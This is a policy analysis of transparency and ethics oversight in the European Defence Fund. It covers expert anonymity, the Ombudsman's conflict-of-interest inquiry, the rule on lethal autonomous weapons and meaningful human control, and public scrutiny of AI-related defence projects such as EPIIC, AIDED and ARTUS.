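The Commission has given Parliament a little information on the results of the ethics review. In June 2023 Özlem Demirel, a member of the European Parliament from The Left group, asked the Commission whether it had ever found a project ethically unacceptable and therefore modified, suspended or rejected it. She also asked who the ethics experts were and how the Commission made sure projects complied with international law.

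The Commission replied on 5 April 2024, almost ten months later. According to Brunet, it said that it had not rejected any proposals with conditional ethics approval, that the funded projects complied with international law, and that it could not publish the experts' names.

The Commission answered the question about rejections only for proposals that the reviewers had already cleared subject to conditions, which are the least likely to fail on ethical grounds. The answer does not show whether the Commission rejected any other proposals as ethically unacceptable.

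According to the reply, reviewers attached conditions to some proposals, so they did more than accept every self-assessment. But without the number of conditional approvals or a description of typical conditions, it is hard to tell how demanding the reviewers are. Even a confirmed total of zero rejections could mean that reviewers are lenient or that companies avoid proposing projects they expect to fail the review. The Commission could publish yearly totals of clearances, conditional clearances and rejections without describing any technology.

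### Why the experts are anonymous

The Commission publishes lists of the outside experts it uses for most EU programmes. The EDF Regulation exempts the fund from this practice, both for experts who score proposals and for those who review the proposals' ethics. Governments know who the experts are, because each expert's home country validates their security credentials and the committee of national representatives receives the list every year.

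The Commission says it withholds the experts' names mainly to protect them from pressure and so safeguard their independence. It also wants to avoid revealing their particular knowledge of the defence industry, which could undermine their security credentials. Both concerns are reasonable, particularly for specialists in a small field whose names might indicate the technology under review.

The ethics experts' anonymity also prevents journalists, campaigners and rival companies from spotting conflicts of interest. The risk is considerable because the Commission recruits partly from defence ministries, business associations and defence companies. The Commission could reduce the problem slightly by publishing how many of the experts are, for example, lawyers, academics or former officers.

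### The conflict-of-interest inquiry

The Ombudsman wrote to the Commission about these risks in December 2022. The Commission's reply indicated that it relied largely on experts' own declarations. In November 2023, she opened an inquiry on her own initiative (OI/5/2023/KR).

Outsiders had trouble following the exchange. In February 2024, Laura Kayali of POLITICO requested the Commission's papers on the matter. She complained that the only two documents DG DEFIS released had already been public for months (Kayali, 2024, *European Defence Fund and conflicts of interest*). The Commission decided on her confirmatory application on 30 August, more than three months after the 24 May deadline. AsktheEU lists the request as partially successful.

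The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts* (December 2024) describes how the Commission checks experts for conflicts of interest. Candidates complete a survey, and Commission staff compare their CVs with the list of applicants. Selected experts must sign a contract containing a code of conduct before they can read any proposals. They then sign a declaration that they have no conflict. The Commission excludes some people from the start, including members of the programme committee and former Commission staff who left less than three years earlier. For the evaluation of proposals, it also avoids assigning two experts of the same nationality, or any expert from the coordinator's country, to the same proposal.

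In the survey, 52 of about 300 candidates declared an actual or possible conflict of interest. Others declared one only after opening the proposals. For the 2021 calls, the Commission removed two evaluators from the topic concerned and reassigned two ethics experts. For the 2022 calls, it reported conflicts involving four evaluators.

The Ombudsman's staff examined nine internal notes on conflicts that experts had declared at this late stage. The European Ombudsman's *Report on the inspection of documents* (November 2024) attributes five of them to 2022, one more than the Commission had reported for that year. Under the code of conduct, the officials who wrote the notes had to consider three types of conflict:

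- **Direct:** the expert helped to prepare the proposal, or works for or helps to manage an applicant.
- **Indirect:** the expert would benefit from the outcome, or has close family or personal ties to someone who would.
- **Potential:** the expert worked for or collaborated with an applicant in the previous three years, or some other circumstance could cast doubt on the expert's impartiality.

Only two of the nine notes covered these possibilities systematically. The Ombudsman could not tell whether officials had failed to carry out a detailed assessment for the other seven or had not written it down. In the EDIDP files, the Commission had similarly recorded a conclusion without its reasons.

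The decisions were cautious. Officials classed all nine cases as potential conflicts, which gave them discretion to keep the experts, but they excluded every expert from at least the proposal concerned. The Commission also showed the Ombudsman three cases, one from EDIDP, in which it had found an undeclared conflict and excluded the expert from the call.

Those three cases were fairly easy to detect, since the expert's employer was an applicant and probably appeared on the CV. The Ombudsman doubted that the checks would reveal a spouse's job, a shareholding or an employer's link to another company unless the expert mentioned it. The Commission had the right to audit experts after their work but had never done so. For the 2021 and 2022 calls, no expert had reported a colleague.

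She closed the inquiry without finding maladministration. She suggested that candidates sign a detailed declaration of interests that includes family and financial ties, as the Commission already requires of some other outside experts. She also suggested that officials use a template to assess the conflicts that experts declare. The inquiry did not examine how well the ethics experts judged the projects.

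In its June 2025 response, *Information from the Commission regarding the suggestions for improvement*, the European Commission promised new survey questions on family connections with the defence industry and direct investments in defence companies. Candidates would name the companies but not the amounts invested. DEFEND-S, the Commission's secure system for evaluating proposals, would automatically compare the answers with the list of applicants. The Commission planned to add information from experts' CVs during 2025 and to have the system later search publication databases and company websites for undeclared links.

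On the template, the Commission replied that it already had a structured record, but agreed to ask experts for the reasons behind a possible conflict. It would also record potential conflicts of candidates excluded early in the process. In *Follow-up to the suggestions in the above-mentioned inquiry*, Anjinho (2025) thanked the Commission for its "genuine efforts".

These changes address the most obvious gaps. However, the survey still depends on honest answers, and a question about direct investments may miss shares held through a fund. The planned searches could catch some undeclared links, but the public will not be able to check the results while the names remain secret.

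## Whether outsiders can scrutinise the AI and autonomy projects

Outside scrutiny matters most for projects that use artificial intelligence (AI) or develop machines that can act without constant human direction. In April 2026 the Commission selected 57 projects worth €1.07 billion, with drones and AI among their focuses (Dell'Omodarme, 2026, in *Defense*). The fund has a rule against certain autonomous weapons, but outsiders need to know a good deal about a system to tell whether it complies.

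### The rule on autonomous weapons

Article 10(6) of the European Union's EDF Regulation denies funding to projects developing "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control". That control must cover "selection and engagement decisions when carrying out strikes against humans", meaning the choice of a target and the decision to attack it. An exception allows the fund to support "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

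The Regulation defines neither lethal autonomous weapons nor meaningful human control, so a lot depends on how the Commission reads a few words:

- **"Possibility":** a weapon may qualify if a person can control it, even if it also has a mode in which nobody does. The law firm CMS describes the rule more strictly, as a duty to ensure meaningful human control.
- **"Humans":** a drone that attacks only radars or other drones seems to fall outside the rule. It is less clear what happens with a weapon that aims at a tank with a crew inside.
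- **"Defensive":** a missile defence system can receive money even if it fires without a human decision. The Regulation does not explain how to treat a countermeasure that may kill people, such as one that fires at a crewed aircraft.

The EU's AI Act does not fill these gaps because it exempts purely military systems. CMS points instead to international humanitarian law. It advises a legal review of any AI that affects targeting, both before deployment and whenever the system's functions change materially.

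To check compliance with the EDF rule, an outsider would need to know what the system can attack and whether a person approves each attack or can only stop it. They would also need to know the operator's working conditions, because an operator who approves every target in two seconds may have little real control. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) lists the main obstacles to controlling military swarms: the mental load on operators, interface design, broken communications and the unpredictability of some swarms. Brunet adds automation bias, the tendency of operators to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for contrary evidence.

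### Six projects and the Commission's answers

In a 2024 report for the Centre Delàs, written with ENAAT, Brunet examined how much the Commission would disclose about six projects from the 2021 call. Each receives more than €40 million, and together they receive €396.7 million, or 34% of the call's budget. The report's summary, however, puts the share at nearly half.

Marc Botenga, a member of the European Parliament from The Left, submitted questions on all six in December 2023, four of them jointly with Özlem Demirel. Thierry Breton answered for the Commission in April 2024.

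| Project and EU funding | Main questions | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOUS2, armoured vehicles, €94.8 million | What will AI do? Will the project build new uncrewed vehicles? | It will consider AI for data, damage management and threat assessment. It will not design, build or test new uncrewed armoured vehicles. |
| EPIIC, fighter cockpits, €75 million | Which tasks will be automatic, and which will the pilot control? Which AI technologies will it use? | Pilots will always supervise the crewed and uncrewed platforms under their responsibility. |
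| EICACS, air combat standards, €74.8 million | What are five technical requirements for the onboard AI? What are the rules for validating and certifying it? | The project is developing guidance on AI functions and will consider existing standards. |
| EPC, patrol corvette, €60 million | Will the final ships use AI, and for what? | It will consider AI for ship control and threat assessment. |
| COUNTERACT, medical countermeasures, €49.1 million | How will it prepare for unknown threats? | It will develop four families of treatments, each to a stated stage. |
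| EuroHAPS, high-altitude surveillance, €43 million | Will AI classify targets, and how often will the classification fail? | It plans no AI or machine learning. |

The Commission's answer on EPIIC does not describe how the pilot and the machine will divide the work. "Supervise" could mean that the pilot approves every attack, or watches several drones and steps in when something looks wrong. The Commission added that it was monitoring the project's AI against the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, but it did not describe the ethics conditions in the grant agreement.

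On EICACS, Botenga asked for at least five requirements. Breton gave none and instead listed bodies and documents whose standards the project would consider. The requirements may not have existed yet, since the project's job was to develop the guidance, but Breton did not say this, nor did he say that they were secret.

Experts discuss military AI and autonomy in public. FCAS Forum's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS* defines levels of autonomy for the Future Combat Air System, a European fighter and drone programme outside the EDF. The white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* covers methods for testing and validating military AI. Their publication suggests that the Commission could have described the type of human control in EPIIC without revealing its design, although neither paper explains how a particular EDF project works.

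The answers on FAMOUS2's vehicles and EuroHAPS's AI were definite and ruled out some of the MEPs' concerns. But Botenga had also asked how often EuroHAPS's target-classification module would fail. Saying there was no AI did not answer that question, because conventional software can also mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one.

### Missing information and concealment

The evidence does not establish Brunet's conclusion that the vague answers demonstrate an "interest in hiding the true concrete objectives" of the projects. The corvette project covered only studies and initial design, so perhaps nobody had decided what AI the final ships would carry. Commission officials also told the fund's evaluators that they had trouble obtaining deliverables, so they may not have known some of the details. To show concealment, Brunet would need evidence that the Commission had more specific information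 and chose to withhold it.

The campaign network ENAAT's own summary of the research, *Opacity and ethical shortfalls in first EDF projects*, goes further than Brunet's findings. It lists a lack of control over uncrewed systems that use AI among the problems identified, whereas Brunet found a lack of information about control. An outsider cannot tell from the answers whether EPIIC's pilots will have enough control.

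An earlier study of 34 projects from the two precursor programmes has similar strengths and weaknesses. For *Fanning the Flames* (2022), a report by the Transnational Institute and its partners, Brunet classified the projects from their public descriptions. He found that six used AI and 23 did not, but he could not tell for the other five, including OCEAN2020, a naval project with 42 partners. The descriptions are not much use for public scrutiny if a specialist cannot tell from them whether a project uses AI.

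The same study searched for publicity about each project in August 2021 and found none for AIDED, a project to detect explosives with AI. However, AIDED did not start until 1 October 2021, according to the European Defence Agency.

### What the ethics reports contain

Published ethics reports on some PADR projects discuss weapons and autonomy in more depth than the Commission's answers do. Domecq, then chief executive of the European Defence Agency, sent the Ombudsman versions with far fewer redactions after she intervened in the Vredesactie case (Domecq, 2020, *Complaint 1529/2019/MG*).

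OCEAN2020 tested uncrewed systems for naval surveillance and interdiction. Its reviewers wrote that it was unclear who would be accountable for an accident. They suggested responsibility could fall on the programmer, the contractor or a commander who deliberately failed to override the system's operator. They still cleared the project without binding conditions, rated its sensitivity as normal, and recommended a code of conduct and an independent ethics check during the project.

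By contrast, reviewers gave ACAMSII, a project on adaptive camouflage clothing, a high sensitivity rating because volunteers would test the clothing. The form may help to explain this, since most of its questions concerned human participants, tissue samples, personal data and environmental harm, as in civilian research, and none specifically concerned human control of a weapon.

The reviewers of TALOS, a laser weapon project, were more demanding. They warned that reflected or scattered light could make it harder to spare civilians, and that the project had to avoid breaching the international ban on blinding laser weapons. They cleared it on several conditions, including:

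- an environmental risk assessment before any field test
- an assessment of whether the weapon would comply with current standards in military ethics
- an ethics and legal manager with experience in the law of armed conflict

The agency removed the reviewers' names and what appear to be details of foreign suppliers from the published report, but a reader can still follow the reasoning.

The released reports also contradict parts of TNI's account. TNI claims that none of the 24 files Vredesactie received mentioned legal review, and that nothing indicated anyone had considered environmental damage. The TALOS report covers both subjects. TNI probably relied on the first, more heavily redacted versions, although the agency had released the fuller ones two years earlier.

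### The request for the AIDED and ARTUS reports

Vredesactie next sought the ethics reports on seven newer PADR projects, including AIDED and ARTUS, a swarm of ground robots. Vranken wrote to the agency on the group's behalf in May (*access to documents request*, 2020).

The agency refused to release anything, mainly because it had not yet signed the grants and feared that disclosure would disrupt its decision-making. It also said the reports contained personal data and commercial information that it would have to remove. Vranken replied that the agency had already announced the projects and told the companies, and he cited the Ombudsman's earlier proposal. The chief executive then decided on his appeal, but the covering email does not give the outcome. The request therefore does not show whether the agency can safely publish the AIDED and ARTUS reports.

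The agency's main objection applied only until it signed the grants, after which it accepted that partial access was possible in principle. It signed the ARTUS grant on 21 December 2020, according to the European Defence Agency's *Autonomous Rough-terrain Transport UGV Swarm (ARTUS)*. A new request after that date would have had a better chance, but by then the public could no longer influence the conditions in the grant agreement.

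Both projects later received a fair amount of publicity. ARTUS ended in January 2023 with a demonstrator to help infantry platoons with transport and observation, according to the European Defence Agency (2023). Defence Industry Europe's *EDA-managed project develops demonstrator for intelligent swarm of robots* (2023) describes two robots that interacted with an operator whose position was available to the system. *ARTUS*, a page by the project leader, Fraunhofer EMI, describes a system that carries supplies without a soldier's direct intervention.

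For AIDED, a drone and two ground robots searched for mock explosives in Belgium in September 2023. Janes (2023) put the technology at readiness level 3 to 4 on a nine-point scale, roughly between a proof of concept and a laboratory test. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for the detection of explosives devices* states that the system plans its own missions. The public even learned from Army Recognition's *EDA monitored artificial intelligence for detection of explosive devices project goes forward* that damp soil, heat and the robots' own movement affected some of the equipment, and that navigation was not always precise enough.

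This information shows that neither robot's stated purpose involves attacking people, so the autonomous weapons rule was not a concern for the projects as described. It does not show how later projects will use the technology, and AIDED already has a 48-month successor, AIDEDex, under the EDF's 2022 call, according to Shephard Media's *EDA's AIDED project showcases autonomous UGV and UAS collaboration*.

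### Which information needs protection

Critics argue that secrecy prevents people from checking weapons they pay for and that could kill civilians. The Commission refuses to release documents partly because they could reveal weaknesses to an enemy and know-how to competitors. Both arguments are stronger for some kinds of information than for others.

The case for secrecy is strongest for technical performance. An enemy who knows when a sensor fails can exploit the failure, and a rival can learn from test data. AIDED shows that some weaknesses can be published, but it was an early prototype, and the same details about equipment in service would be more dangerous.

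It is harder to decide which information about autonomy should be secret. What a drone does after losing contact with its operator is central to human control, but disclosing it would also help anyone trying to jam the signal. Disclosing whether a person must approve each attack on people would reveal much less. The European Commission already publishes detailed descriptions of what it wants to fund, such as *EDF 2026 Call Topic Descriptions* (2025), and it could add a sentence on human approval to each relevant factsheet.

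Ethics conditions are often publishable, as the TALOS report shows, and they may also indicate how much the review changes a project. Breton told Parliament that consortia with conditional clearance had met the requirements while preparing their grant agreements. Without seeing the conditions, outsiders cannot tell whether the consortia redesigned a system or just appointed an adviser. iMUGS, an EDIDP project on ground robots, produced a 54-page deliverable called *Ethical and legal aspects of the operational use of unmanned ground systems* (2022). The Belgian Royal Military Academy's catalogue lists it, so anyone requesting it can at least name the exact document.

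Spending is the easiest thing for outsiders to check. Two weeks after the April 2026 awards, Fiott (2026) published an analysis showing that France, Italy, Germany and Spain still dominated participation, while smaller countries were becoming more active. National contributions can be harder to trace. TNI reported in 2022 that the Dutch government would not disclose which projects it co-financed, citing commercial confidentiality, although the EU published its own payments to each partner.

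### Who can look inside

Defenders of secrecy can also point out that the public does not have to do all the checking. Several groups have access that outsiders lack, but each has a limited role:

- **Security-cleared experts** read the full proposal, but they judge a plan, not the finished system.
- **Member states** can discuss a project's security aspects in closed committee meetings. They can also appoint a project manager, whom the Commission must consult on progress before it pays. They have a strong interest in weapons that work, but they are also the customers.
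- **The European Court of Auditors** examines the fund's accounts, which may show whether a consortium spent its grant properly but not whether an operator has enough time to stop an attack.
- **The European Ombudsman** can read withheld files but does not assess the technology.

These checks make it less likely that a project could openly break the rules unnoticed. They are less useful for a disputed case, such as a drone swarm whose operator has a few seconds to object. The Regulation does not require any of these groups to publish a finding on human control, so the public would not learn how they had resolved such a case.

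### Proposals for civilian review

Brunet wants civilian ethics committees and independent experts from outside the military to examine every AI system in the fund, with nobody who has interests in the arms industry taking part. He considers the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI insufficient because AI systems are not completely reliable, reproducible or explainable, which makes it difficult to hold anyone responsible for civilian deaths. TNI would focus on swarms and on loitering drones, which circle an area until they find a target, because it sees them as the most likely to become weapons without human control.

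Independent reviewers would address a weakness, since the Commission recruits some of its current experts from defence ministries and companies. But Brunet's standard of complete reliability would rule out almost any weapon, with or without AI. He also wants the committees to judge projects against the EU's founding values, including the promotion of peace. This would draw them into the political dispute over whether the EU should fund weapons at all. ENAAT has opposed such funding since 2016.

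A narrower task would be more practical. Civilian reviewers with security clearance could read the technical files and check who approves an attack, what happens when communications fail, and whether the consortium has met its ethics conditions. They could publish a short finding without the sensitive details, much as the European Defence Agency did for TALOS.
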